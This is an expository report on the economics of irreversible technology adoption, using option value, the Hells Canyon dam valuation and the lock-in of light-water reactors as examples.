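# When immediate benefits justify irreversible dependence on a technology

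## The choice between a gain now and the ability to turn back

Some technologies bring benefits as soon as people adopt them but are hard or impossible to give up afterwards. Adopters build equipment around them, train for them and let older methods lapse, which makes it more expensive to change course later. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when an early gain is worth losing the ability to turn back, at first for dams and forests. Economic historians have asked why old decisions about railways and typewriters still constrain people who had no part in them. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), which firms, hospitals and governments are building into their work before anyone knows its long-run effects.

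### Path dependence, lock-in, sunk cost and exit cost

Path dependence means that earlier choices shape which later choices are possible or affordable. The usual example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his machine around 1870 to stop its typebars from jamming. By the 1890s engineers had other ways to prevent jamming. But typists had learned touch typing on QWERTY machines from the start, so firms bought those machines, and new typists learned the layout that firms used. Makers of rival machines switched to QWERTY because changing a keyboard was cheap and retraining typists was expensive.

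David thought the world had settled on the wrong keyboard, and he pointed to US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. According to the economic historian Puffert's *Path Dependence*, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found the evidence for Dvorak dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. They largely did not dispute David's account of how QWERTY won. The keyboard is therefore a fair example of past events shaping which technology wins, but weak evidence that the winner was the worse choice.

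Users are locked in to a technology when each would lose more than they gain by leaving on their own, even if an alternative would serve everyone better. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to this in experiments with more than 1,000 US college students. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 to give up the app for four weeks while everyone else kept it, but would have paid $24 to have all participating students at their university, themselves included, deactivate it together. The same design showed no such reversal for map apps. The most common reason TikTok users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Only 57 per cent of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study, so the dollar figures may not carry over to users in general.

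Liebowitz and Margolis object in general to stories of this kind. If everyone would gain by moving together, somebody can profit by organising the move, for instance by selling the better product below cost until enough people use it. If organising the move would cost more than it gains, staying put is efficient. Puffert replies that adopters usually lack the foresight this requires, and that by the time they know which technology is better, switching is no longer cheap. W. Brian Arthur's formal model of lock-in has the same feature. Puffert's reply seems right for new technologies, because adopters do not know their long-run effects.

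A sunk cost is money already spent that cannot be recovered. Suppose a household's old boiler costs 900 a year to run, while a new one would cost 600 a year to run plus 400 a year to buy. The household should keep the old boiler, because 900 is less than 1,000, even if it would never choose that model again. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. George Stephenson took the standard railway gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half the world's railway routes still use it, although none of the original equipment survives in service. The gauge has lasted because track and wheels have to match and never all wear out at once.

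Exit cost is everything a society or organisation must spend or lose to stop using a technology. Until 3 September 1967, Sweden drove on the left, although its neighbours drove on the right and more than 90 per cent of Swedes had cars with the steering wheel on the left, as is usual for driving on the right. In a 1955 referendum, 83 per cent of voters rejected a change, but parliament approved it in 1963. No driver could have switched sides alone. The cost of moving the road signs was an exit cost and had a bearing on the decision, unlike the money Sweden had already spent on them, which was a sunk cost.

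### What cannot be reversed, and how far

In this report, a dependence is irreversible if the cost of leaving it is prohibitive or if no amount of spending would be enough. Many dependences are hard to reverse without reaching either point. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look much like the old one but have a different ecology. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 91 scientific articles that use these terms. Some articles used "irreversible" categorically, as for an extinct species, while others used it relative to a human timescale, as for a change that nature might undo in some thousands of years. About three quarters of the articles did not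 define the terms.

The legal scholar Sunstein (2010) argued in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time moves in only one direction. Calling a loss irreversible is therefore not very informative unless we specify what cannot be reversed, by when, and with what resources.

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, set two conditions for calling a technology reversible. Society must be able to stop developing and deploying it, and to undo its undesirable outcomes. A country may meet the first condition by closing its last reactor and still have to manage the waste for a period that Bergen puts at 5,000 to 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Bergen concluded that reversibility is a matter of degree and varies with the technology and the country.

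A society that depends on a technology can also lose the alternative, meaning the older way of doing the job. This loss is easy to miss because nothing visible happens. In the 1980s US weapons laboratories made a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for the W76 nuclear warhead. When the responsible agency came to refurbish the warheads two decades later, it could not readily make the material again. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that the agency spent $69 million on the problem and that the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes the auditors as saying that the agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The skill had lapsed from disuse without anyone deciding to abandon it, though in this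 case the agency was able to recover it with money and time.

### A two-period example

Suppose a government has to decide whether to adopt a technology. Adopting it yields $4 billion now. Later, the technology is equally likely to prove good, which yields another $10 billion, or bad, which costs $12 billion. Never adopting it yields $0.

If nobody can undo the adoption, adopting now is worth

4 + ½ × 10 − ½ × 12 = 4 + 5 − 6 = 3.

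Adopting now has an expected value of 3, so an ordinary cost-benefit test, which compares adopting with never adopting, would approve it. But the government can also wait. It then gives up the immediate benefit of 4, learns whether the technology is good, and adopts only if it is. Waiting is worth ½ × 10 = 5, which is 2 more than adopting now.

If the government can instead leave later at an exit cost of 3, it pays 3 rather than losing 12 when the technology turns out bad. Adopting now is then worth 4 + 5 − 1.5 = 7.5, more than the 5 from waiting.

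If adoption is again irreversible, but the government can learn nothing without adopting, waiting means facing the same gamble later without the early gain of 4. That gamble is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so the government would decline it, and waiting is worth 0. Adopting now is better because it is worth 4 − 1 = 3.

Option value, which economists also call quasi-option value, is the extra worth of a choice that leaves other choices open while something is still to be learned. In the irreversible case it is 5, because waiting is worth 5 if news arrives and 0 if none does. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) defines option value this way and distinguishes it from a related measure in finance, which is the value of the best plan with waiting allowed minus the value of the best now-or-never plan. Here that difference is 5 − 3 = 2. Option value is never negative, since news cannot hurt someone who is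 free to ignore it, but the net advantage of waiting can be. With an exit cost of 3, the net advantage is −2.5.

### The adopt-now rule

Write *b* for the immediate benefit, *p* for the probability of the bad outcome, *G* for the later gain if the technology is good, *H* for the harm if it is bad, and *K* for the exit cost. After adopting and drawing the bad outcome, the government either leaves or puts up with the harm, whichever is cheaper, so it loses the smaller of *K* and *H*. Then:

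- adopting now is worth *b* + (1 − *p*)*G* − *p* × min(*K*, *H*);
- waiting for the truth is worth (1 − *p*)*G*.

Subtract one line from the other and the term in *G* cancels. When waiting reveals the truth, the government should adopt now only if

*b* > *p* × min(*K*, *H*).

Adopting the technology is justified only if the immediate benefit exceeds the expected loss, which is the probability of the bad outcome times the smaller of the exit cost and the harm. In the example, the benefit is 4. The expected loss is 6 without an exit and 1.5 with an exit cost of 3. It equals the benefit when the exit cost is 8.

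In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) derived the irreversible version of this rule for land development. The general theorems date from 1974, and adding an exit cost is a small extension. Fisher and Hanemann also noted that the rule does not rule out irreversible acts. If the first-period benefit is large enough, full immediate development is the right choice, even though better information will come later.

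The surprising thing about the rule is what drops out. The size of the long-run gain, *G*, plays no part, because a government that waits collects that gain too. Raise the +10 to +100 and irreversible adoption now is worth 48, but waiting is worth 50. An advocate of speed who points to the enormous good a technology may eventually do has therefore not yet given a reason for speed. What counts is the immediate benefit in a strict sense: the gain from adopting now that would be lost by adopting later. (If people die for want of a medicine during the delay, that loss belongs in *b*, and it may be very large.)

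If the exit cost is smaller than the immediate benefit, adopting now is right whatever *p* is, because the government would come out ahead even if failure were certain. This is a strong argument for spending money early to keep exit costs low, since probabilities are usually the numbers people know least about.

But *K* has to include any harm that remains after the government stops using the technology. If stopping costs 3 and the remaining harm is 6, the true exit cost is 9. Half of that is 4.5, so waiting is again the better choice. If the old way of doing the job has disappeared in the meantime, *K* also has to include the cost of rebuilding it.

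### What the rule assumes

The rule is based on four assumptions: there is one decision-maker, the odds are known, learning is complete, and there are no rivals. Each assumption fails in some cases, and the example gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

When many people decide separately, nobody applies the rule on behalf of the group. Each student who joins TikTok weighs their own benefit against how hard it would be for them to leave, but doesn't count the pressure that one more user puts on people who haven't joined. A whole population can therefore adopt a technology one person at a time, even when the group would have done better to wait.

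The odds matter a good deal when a technology is hard to abandon. In the irreversible case, the government should adopt if the probability of the bad outcome is below one third and wait if it is above, so two experts who estimate it at 25 and 40 per cent will give opposite advice. For possible catastrophes, there may be no agreed probability. According to the OECD paper, waiting may improve knowledge of the odds, which is true if somebody is doing the research.

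Waiting seldom reveals everything the government needs to know. If there is only some chance that it reveals the truth, and the government declines the technology when it learns nothing, the expected value of waiting is that chance times 5. This exceeds the value of irreversible adoption, which is 3, only if the chance is above 60 per cent. Anyone arguing for delay therefore needs to explain what people will learn in the meantime.

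Rivals reduce the value of waiting. If a competitor moves first and takes half of the later gain, waiting is worth 2.5 to the government, while adopting now is still worth 3. Avoiding that loss becomes part of the immediate benefit of adopting, even though the technology is no safer than before.

The example also treats a later gain as equal to a gain now. Traeger considers a project that costs 1 and then returns either 4 or nothing, with even odds. Starting it immediately has an expected value of 1. Waiting to learn the return first has an expected value of 1.5 before discounting for the delay, so waiting is better only for someone who values a unit of welfare next period at more than two thirds of a unit today.

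Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone controls on greenhouse gases until the science improves. Postponement keeps money uncommitted, but the planet warms in the meantime, and the warming may be as hard to undo as the spending. Either choice can therefore cause a lasting loss, and the analyst has to estimate both.

There is little evidence on how large option value is in real decisions. The OECD cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the compensation respondents wanted for deciding at once instead of having another year to learn was more than 75 per cent of what they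 would pay on average for the improvement.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The argument so far depends on where the information comes from. In learning by waiting, knowledge about a technology's effects arrives with time, whether or not the technology is widely used, while in learning by doing it arrives only through use. Fisher and Hanemann called these independent and dependent learning, and they accepted their critics' point that the case for holding back weakens when only development can produce the information. The government is then comparing adoption with never finding out, so the long-run gain counts again, and adoption comes out ahead because 4 + 5 is more than 6.

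Fisher and Hanemann's example of learning by doing is oil off the California coast, where a company drills exploratory wells to find out whether a structure holds commercial quantities. Their example of learning by waiting is biologists' research on the medicinal properties of wild plants, which does not require clearing the land. They suspected that learning by waiting was more common in environmental disputes, because the main uncertainty there concerns the costs of development and the value of what it destroys, and research can address both. They recognized that someone has to pay for the research, and a government that waits without funding any may learn nothing.

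Whether we can learn about a technology without using it is a question of fact that has to be settled for each technology. The same question arises in models of how fast to deploy AI. Those who want to adopt quickly tend to say that we can learn only through use. Even where they are right, they still have to establish how much use is needed, a question Fisher and Hanemann raised.

Suppose the government adopts irreversibly on a tenth of the full scale, and that this is enough to show whether the technology is good or bad. The government gains 0.4 now. If the technology is good, the government expands its use and gains the whole 10; if it is bad, the government loses 1.2. The trial is worth 0.4 + 5 − 0.6 = 4.8, compared with 3 for full adoption, and is nearly as good as learning this without a trial. If the trial has to cover half the country to show the result, it is worth 4. If the harm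 appears only when everybody uses the technology, the trial has to be as large as full adoption and is worth 3.

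## The Hells Canyon dam: the first calculation that priced irreversibility

Nobody can test a large dam by building a tenth of it, so the decision to build has to rest on forecasts. A dispute over a proposed dam in Hells Canyon, on the border of Idaho and Oregon, led economists to put numbers on an irreversible loss. There the Snake River runs through the deepest gorge in North America. Because the gorge is narrow and steep and the river is large, the canyon offered excellent sites for generating electricity, but a reservoir would have flooded it permanently.

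### The licence dispute

In 1958 Pacific Northwest Power, a joint venture of four private companies, applied for a licence to build a dam at High Mountain Sheep. According to Time's *Power*, it was to be 670 feet high and cost $257 million. A group of public utilities applied to build a rival dam nearby. In 1960 the Interior Department asked for a delay because it expected other projects to supply enough power for some years and wanted time to study whether salmon and steelhead (a sea-going trout) could get past high dams. The research did not require building this dam, so it was a case of learning by waiting. In 1962 the department suggested that the federal government might build the dam itself. In 1964 the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, chose the private companies by three votes to two.

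In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the commission. The Interior Department had complained that the commission never properly considered a federal dam. Justice William O. Douglas agreed in the majority opinion, but he also questioned whether anyone should build a dam there at all. The commission and its hearing examiner had assumed that somebody must build it soon, but neither had found that delay would harm the public. Douglas wrote that the law did not require "the immediate construction of as many projects as possible". The commission had to consider future demand for power, other ways of generating it, and the public interest in wild rivers, salmon and wildlife. In the terms of the adopt-now rule, the commission had shown that the dam would be useful but had not shown its immediate benefit, which is what the region would lose by building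 later.

Justice John Harlan dissented, joined by Justice Potter Stewart. He pointed out that the commission had more than 14,000 pages of testimony and exhibits, and that none of the parties still maintained that the site needed no dam. He thought the majority had substituted its own preferences for the commission's judgment. The majority's evidence also included a forecast, quoted by Douglas, that nuclear power might supply about a third of all energy by the end of the century, but it supplied far less.

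### Valuing the dam and the canyon

The commission now had to compare building a dam with leaving the canyon undammed. John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified at the new hearings. He had co-written a 1958 book that compared earlier plans for dams in the same canyon and treated the beauty of wild places as outside economics. By 1967 he argued instead that if people value a wild canyon, its loss is a cost of the dam like any other.

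Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) published the analysis in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*. In their model, a planner tries to maximise the combined benefits of wild and developed land, minus the cost of development, over all future years. The planner discounts later amounts, so at a discount rate of 9 per cent, $109 next year counts as $100 now. The model represents irreversibility with a single constraint, which is that the amount of developed land can never fall.

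That constraint changes what the planner should do today. Suppose the best share of an area to develop is 60 per cent now but will be only 30 per cent in twenty years. If developed land could be returned to the wild, the planner would develop 60 per cent and later restore half of it. Since it cannot, the planner should develop less than 60 per cent now, even though this year's costs and benefits alone would justify more.

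The economists expected the benefits of damming Hells Canyon and of preserving it to diverge steadily. A dam's benefit is what it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. A dam keeps the technology of the year it was built, while power companies replace old coal and nuclear plants with better ones. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, reported that the cost of power from such plants had fallen by about 4.5 per cent a year for two decades. Allowing for further progress cut the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11 per cent, but cut its net value by about half, because the dam was only slightly cheaper than the alternatives. If power costs 90 from a dam and 100 from the alternative, the dam saves 10, and a 5 per cent fall in the alternative's cost halves that saving.

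The canyon's value would grow because nobody can make another one. The economists assumed that the number of visits people wanted to make would rise by 10 per cent a year until the canyon was full, after 20 years, and that rising incomes would raise what people would pay for a given amount of use by 5 per cent a year. Together these rates make the canyon's annual value grow by 15.5 per cent a year, so $1 of value in the first year becomes about $18 after 20 years. Growth then slows because the canyon can hold no more visitors without spoiling the visit.

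The dam's advantage could only shrink, so the best time to build it was immediately, and if it was not worth building then, it never would be.

Krutilla and his colleagues did not try to measure everything the canyon was worth. They worked out the smallest first-year benefit that would justify leaving it alone:

benefit needed = present value of the dam ÷ present value of $1 of first-year canyon benefit.

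At a discount rate of 9 per cent, the dam was worth $13,809,000. Each dollar of first-year canyon benefit, growing as described, was worth $172.35. Dividing the first figure by the second gives $80,122, the first-year benefit at which the canyon would be worth as much as the dam.

Their estimate of the actual first-year benefit was $895,000, about eleven times as much. It consisted of:

- 84,000 visitor days on the river at $5 each, or $420,000;
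- 7,000 days of big-game hunting at $25, or $175,000;
- 1,000 days of bird hunting at $10, or $10,000;
- 29,000 days of hunting that the dam would have made less enjoyable, at $10, or $290,000.

A conventional analysis would have favoured the dam. Before any allowance for technical progress or the loss of the canyon, the dam's benefits averaged $2.9 million a year, more than three times the canyon's first-year benefit.

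### How far to trust the result

The $895,000 is a rough figure. The economists projected visitor numbers forward to 1976 and chose values per day without surveying what visitors would pay. The values looked conservative beside the prices people paid for private fishing and hunting rights. But the conclusion would hold with a smaller amount. A survey for 1969 counted about 47,000 visitor days on the river, and at $5 each these alone come to about $234,000, which is more than the highest threshold in any of the cases they published, $147,422.

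The growth rates matter more. If the canyon's value had stayed constant for ever, $1 a year would have been worth only $11.11 at a 9 per cent discount rate, the threshold would have been about $1.24 million, and the calculation would have favoured the dam. On the same figures, modest permanent growth of roughly 2.5 per cent a year would have been enough to favour preserving the canyon. Still, the slowest case in the published tables has the canyon's value growing by nearly 12 per cent a year at first, so the sensitivity tests never covered a future in which wilderness recreation grew slowly. The economists did check that their assumptions gave a plausible result. The implied price of a visit in the final year was equivalent to a fee of about $10 at the incomes of the time.

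The estimate for the canyon left out fish losses outside the flooded area, and the estimate for the dam left out the cost of disposing of radioactive waste from the nuclear plants that might generate the power instead.

### The discount rate

People often expect a high discount rate to favour development, because it shrinks the distant benefits of preservation. In Hells Canyon the effect was small:

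| Discount rate | Present value of the dam | Present value of $1 of first-year canyon benefit | First-year benefit needed to block the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $18,540,000 | $263.49 | $70,363 |
| 9% | $13,809,000 | $172.35 | $80,122 |
| 10% | $9,861,000 | $121.91 | $80,888 |

Most of a dam's costs come at the start and its benefits arrive over decades, so a higher discount rate lowers its value as well as the canyon's. Raising the rate from 8 to 10 per cent cut the dam's value by 47 per cent and the canyon's by 54 per cent, so the threshold rose by only 15 per cent. If the amount people would pay grew by 4 per cent a year instead of 5, the threshold was almost the same at both discount rates.

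The discount rate matters much more when a technology's benefits come immediately and its harms come later. A $12 billion harm 30 years from now counts as $8.9 billion today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, but only $0.9 billion at 9 per cent. Two governments that agree on every fact about such a technology can therefore reach opposite decisions if they use different discount rates.

### Congress closes the canyon to new dams

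The calculation did not settle the case. After the new hearings, the commission's examiner again recommended a licence, though he advised against starting construction before September 1975. Congress ended the dispute at the end of that year. Public Law 94-199 (1975) created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the commission from licensing any new dam there. The law did not affect existing dams, including one Idaho Power had built in the canyon, but it cancelled the authorisation for another dam downstream. According to the White House's *Notice to the Press* (1976), the area covered about 662,000 acres.

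A later Congress can repeal that law, but nobody could have restored the canyon after it was flooded. Fisher and colleagues had similarly pointed out that a decision not to build, which they advised, could be revised if, for example, the long fall in energy costs reversed, and oil prices did rise steeply the following year.

### What Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved

The $80,122 figure excludes option value. Krutilla and Cicchetti left it out because the case for preserving the canyon was already stronger without it, but they named it as a research priority because it might decide a closer case. Their calculation put a price on what the dam would destroy but assumed the future was known. Two papers published in 1974 dealt with the other loss, that of the ability to respond to new information.

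One was Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The argument needs only two periods. Let *b* again be the immediate benefit of developing the land, and let *X* be the later gain from having it developed instead of wild. *X* may be negative, and its value is unknown now but will be known before the second period.

As in the adopt-now rule, the good outcomes cancel, because a planner who waits can still collect them. Developing now is therefore right only if

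*b* + E[min(*X*, 0)] > 0,

where E means the expected value, and min(*X*, 0) is *X* when *X* is negative and zero otherwise.

Now take a planner who forgets that news is coming and puts the average of *X* in place of *X* itself. This planner develops if

*b* + min(E[*X*], 0) > 0.

This test is easier to pass, or at best equally hard, because averaging lets good outcomes cancel bad ones. The gap between the two tests is

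min(E[*X*], 0) − E[min(*X*, 0)],

which is never negative. It is the option value, and in the two-period example it comes to 5.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, proved the corresponding result for all-or-nothing choices. His example was a ring motorway around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. He called this the irreversibility effect.

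### When the prospect of learning does not favour caution

In Arrow and Fisher's proof, benefits are proportional to the amount of land developed. The effect can fail when each further unit adds less benefit than the last, as is true of many decisions about how much of something to use.

Larry Epstein gave a general test in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980). Let *x* be the amount used now, and let *V* be the best that people can expect to do afterwards, given *x* and their beliefs at that point. The test depends on how much *V* changes when people use a little more now. If this change is a concave function of their beliefs (one that bends downwards), better information favours using less now, and if it is convex, using more. If it is neither, the test is inconclusive. In the land example the change is min(E[*X*], 0), which is concave, so the effect holds.

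A simple case shows how it can fail. A country has 100 units of a resource. It consumes some now and can invest the rest in either or both of two projects. One project will triple what goes into it, and the other will lose everything. If the country will learn which project succeeds before it invests, each unit it saves becomes 3. If not, the safe course is to split the savings equally, and each unit becomes 1.5.

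Suppose the welfare from consuming *c* in either period is −1/*c*, so that a lean period is very bad. The country should then consume 55 units now if it expects no news and 63 if it does, because news makes the later period more comfortable and so leaves more to spare for the present. If welfare is instead the square root of *c*, lean periods matter less and the higher return on saving matters more, so the country should consume 40 units now without the prospect of news and 25 with it.

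In *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000), Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich found the same dividing line for pollution that builds up over time. In their basic model, with a standard family of welfare functions, the prospect of better science favours cutting pollution early only if relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly people dislike proportional risks, is below one. Relative risk aversion is one half for the square root and two for −1/*c*. Economists often assume values above one, for which the prospect of better science does not favour early cuts.

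*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives more support to caution. Its analytical and numerical results suggest that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. The effect holds whenever information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility.

That last condition is the useful one for decisions about technology. If adoption is a yes-or-no choice that leaves nothing else to decide, later information is worthless to those who have adopted, and the irreversibility effect holds regardless of their attitude to risk. But if adopters can still act on the information, for instance by running the technology more safely, it may be worth as much to them as to those who waited.

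### When delay is irreversible too

Greenhouse gas control is the standard case in which acting and waiting both have permanent effects, because acting sinks money into equipment for cutting emissions and waiting adds gas to the atmosphere. Charles Kolstad, in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996), pointed out that the extra gas restricts later choices only if people would eventually want emissions below zero. Otherwise, they can make up for high emissions now by emitting less later. In his simulations, the money sunk in equipment mattered more, so the prospect of learning favoured somewhat weaker controls at first.

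This result is only about flexibility. The damage the gas does in the meantime still counts in full against waiting, and if the chance of catastrophe is large enough, people might well wish they could remove gas from the atmosphere. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000) treats the sunk cost of a policy and the permanent damage it prevents as opposing considerations whose balance differs from case to case.

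Not building the dam at Hells Canyon would also have had some lasting effects, because other plants would have generated the power and their waste would have outlasted any reservoir.

### An investment threshold

Companies face a similar decision when they consider building a factory. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that most investments are largely irreversible but can be delayed while the firm learns about prices and costs. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, had already stated the rule that a firm should invest only when deferring the project would cost more than the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting.

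Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned this into a formula in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), for the case in which news never stops arriving. Let *I* be the cost of the project, which the firm cannot recover, and *V* the value of the finished project, which moves up and down at random. The chance to invest is itself worth something, and in their model it is worth *A* × *V*^β, where *A* and β are constants. The firm should wait until *V* reaches a threshold *V*\*. At that point two conditions hold. The chance to invest is worth exactly what investing would yield, *V*\* − *I*, and a small rise in *V* adds the same amount to both. Together these give

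*V*\* = *I* × β / (β − 1).

The value of β depends on three rates: the yearly volatility of the project's value, σ; the discount rate, ρ; and the return the firm gives up each year by not having the project, δ. It is the solution greater than 1 of

½σ²β(β − 1) + (ρ − δ)β − ρ = 0.

If volatility is 20 per cent and ρ and δ are both 4 per cent, the equation reduces to β(β − 1) = 2, so β is 2 and the threshold is twice the cost. A dam that costs $257 million would pass an ordinary test as soon as it was worth more than that, but by this rule the company should wait until it is worth $514 million.

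If the volatility doubles to 40 per cent, the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost. If δ doubles to 8 per cent instead, the threshold falls to 1.4 times the cost, because waiting now means giving up more. The rate δ plays the same role as the immediate benefit *b* in the two-period rule.

The formula assumes that no rival can take the project while the firm waits, and that the firm learns by watching the project's value change rather than by building it. It also requires an estimate of volatility. An electricity company can base this estimate on past prices, but no such record exists for a technology that nobody has used yet.

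## Light-water reactors: a design chosen before the alternatives were known

When the United States chose a reactor design in the early 1950s, nobody had run a nuclear power station, so there were no past costs to study. Engineers had proposed many combinations of fuel, coolant and moderator (the material that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms). Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator, now make up roughly 85 per cent of the world's power reactors and about 90 per cent of nuclear generating capacity. Most are pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water under enough pressure to stop it boiling.

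Few people in the 1950s would have predicted that light-water reactors would become the dominant design. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate at first, and light water won for reasons that had little to do with the technology itself.

### From submarines to power stations

*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes the choice of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a submarine that could stay under water for weeks, which diesel submarines could not do because their engines need air. Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, needed a small reactor quickly. Ordinary water suited him because it allowed a compact design and engineers had long experience of pumps and steam. Water absorbs neutrons, so the reactor needs enriched uranium, but the United States already had enrichment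 plants for its weapons.

USS Nautilus, which first sailed on nuclear power in January 1955, had a pressurised-water reactor. The Navy also tried an alternative in a second submarine, USS Seawolf, which used liquid sodium as its coolant. Seawolf's steam system leaked, and the Navy replaced its reactor with a pressurised-water one. This was a fair test of what worked in a submarine, where space is scarce and cost matters less than it does to an electricity company.

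In 1953 the government cancelled a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier and had the design turned into a civilian power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Rickover's team supervised the work and Westinghouse built the reactor, which reached full power in December 1957. Its electricity cost far more than coal power, but the government wanted to show quickly that atomic energy had peaceful uses, and adapting a naval design saved years. Britain had already opened a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated station at Calder Hall in 1956.

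Exports were the next reason for haste. Gas-graphite reactors and heavy-water reactors (whose water contains a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs few neutrons) can run on natural uranium. That appealed to Britain, France and Canada, which did not want to rely on American fuel. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States was the main supplier in the West. In 1958 it signed an agreement with Euratom, the European atomic energy community, that offered loans and fuel guarantees for about 1,000 megawatts of American-designed reactors, and light water was the only American design ready to sell.

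In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price, taking on the risk of cost overruns. It and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants on such terms and lost heavily on them, by some estimates close to $1 billion. Electricity companies took the prices as evidence that nuclear power had become cheap, and ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967. Oyster Creek did not start up until 1969, so the buyers had committed themselves before any plant of that generation had produced operating data.

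The rival designs then lost most of their home markets. France gave up its gas-graphite design in 1969 and built pressurised-water reactors under an American licence. Sweden abandoned its heavy-water programme at about the same time. Britain continued with gas cooling for longer, but its newest station, Sizewell B, opened in 1995 as a pressurised-water plant. Canada kept to heavy water and sold some reactors abroad, and India built heavy-water reactors of its own, so these designs still account for about a tenth of the world's reactors.

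### What the early start gained

The Navy's immediate benefit was large, since a submarine that rarely has to surface is much harder to find, but the civilian benefit was small at first. Coal was cheap, so delaying Shippingport by several years would have cost consumers nothing, and the government's gains from hurrying were mostly diplomatic.

The benefit grew in the 1970s, when oil became expensive. France, which had little coal or oil, built dozens of similar pressurised-water reactors in quick succession, and by 1990 nuclear power supplied about three quarters of its electricity. It could do this because it had a working design and suppliers who knew how to build it. If France had waited for a better reactor, it would probably have burned imported fuel in the meantime. The nuclear electricity it would have gone without is part of *b*, the immediate benefit in the adopt-now rule, and for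 France it was substantial.

### Arthur's model of adoption

Cowan was applying a theory that W. Brian Arthur first set out in a working paper on choices between technologies that improve with use. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gave hydroelectric power as a counterexample, because it becomes more expensive with use as the good dam sites run out. Reactors are more like aircraft, which improve as engineers learn from the ones already flying. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), showed how such learning can lock an economy into one technology through small historical accidents.

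Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Type R naturally prefers A and type S naturally prefers B, and each new buyer is equally likely to be either. Each technology becomes more valuable by 1 with every past user:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + past users of A | 7 + past users of B |
| Type S | 7 + past users of A | 10 + past users of B |

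For reactors, A is the gas-graphite design and B is the light-water design. Type R countries are then those without enrichment plants, and type S countries are those with them.

At first, each buyer follows its own preference. Suppose the first six buyers are S, S, R, S, S and S, so light water has five users and gas-graphite has one. If the seventh buyer is type R, it gets 10 + 1 = 11 from gas-graphite and 7 + 5 = 12 from light water, so it chooses light water. That widens the lead, and every later buyer of either type chooses light water too. The market is locked once either design leads by more than three users. France's decision in 1969 resembles the seventh buyer's.

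Until then, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each buyer. If a buyer who is indifferent follows its natural preference, the market locks in after 16 buyers on average. A technology that begins with a lead of *k* users wins with probability (4 + *k*)/8, so each has an even chance when they start level. Two naval reactors would give light water a 75 per cent chance of winning, and four would make it certain to win, before any electricity company had chosen a reactor.

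Lock-in also becomes more expensive to undo as the lead grows. When light water leads by 4, a subsidy of 1 makes a type R buyer indifferent, and one such purchase brings the lead back to 3 and reopens the market. When light water leads by 20, the first type R buyer needs a subsidy of 17, the next needs 16, and so on, for a total of 153 even if every buyer in that period is type R. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in, while a large enough subsidy can shift the whole market to the other technology. He suggested that a government could instead pay to explore promising technologies that few people have adopted.

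If light water wins in this example, type R buyers get 3 less than they would have got from an equally developed rival, and type S buyers get 3 more, so nothing makes the outcome wasteful. Waste arises when one technology has more room to improve than the other. In another of Arthur's examples, the first buyer would get 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster and would be better for everyone if more than thirty people used it. Each buyer in turn chooses A, so nobody ever uses B.

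### The assumptions behind the result

In Arthur's model, buyers cannot wait, because they must replace their old machines as soon as they wear out. They also look only at past users and do not predict what later buyers will do. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can sell it at a loss to attract users. Learning also never levels off in the model. If it did, Arthur noted, both technologies might survive side by side.

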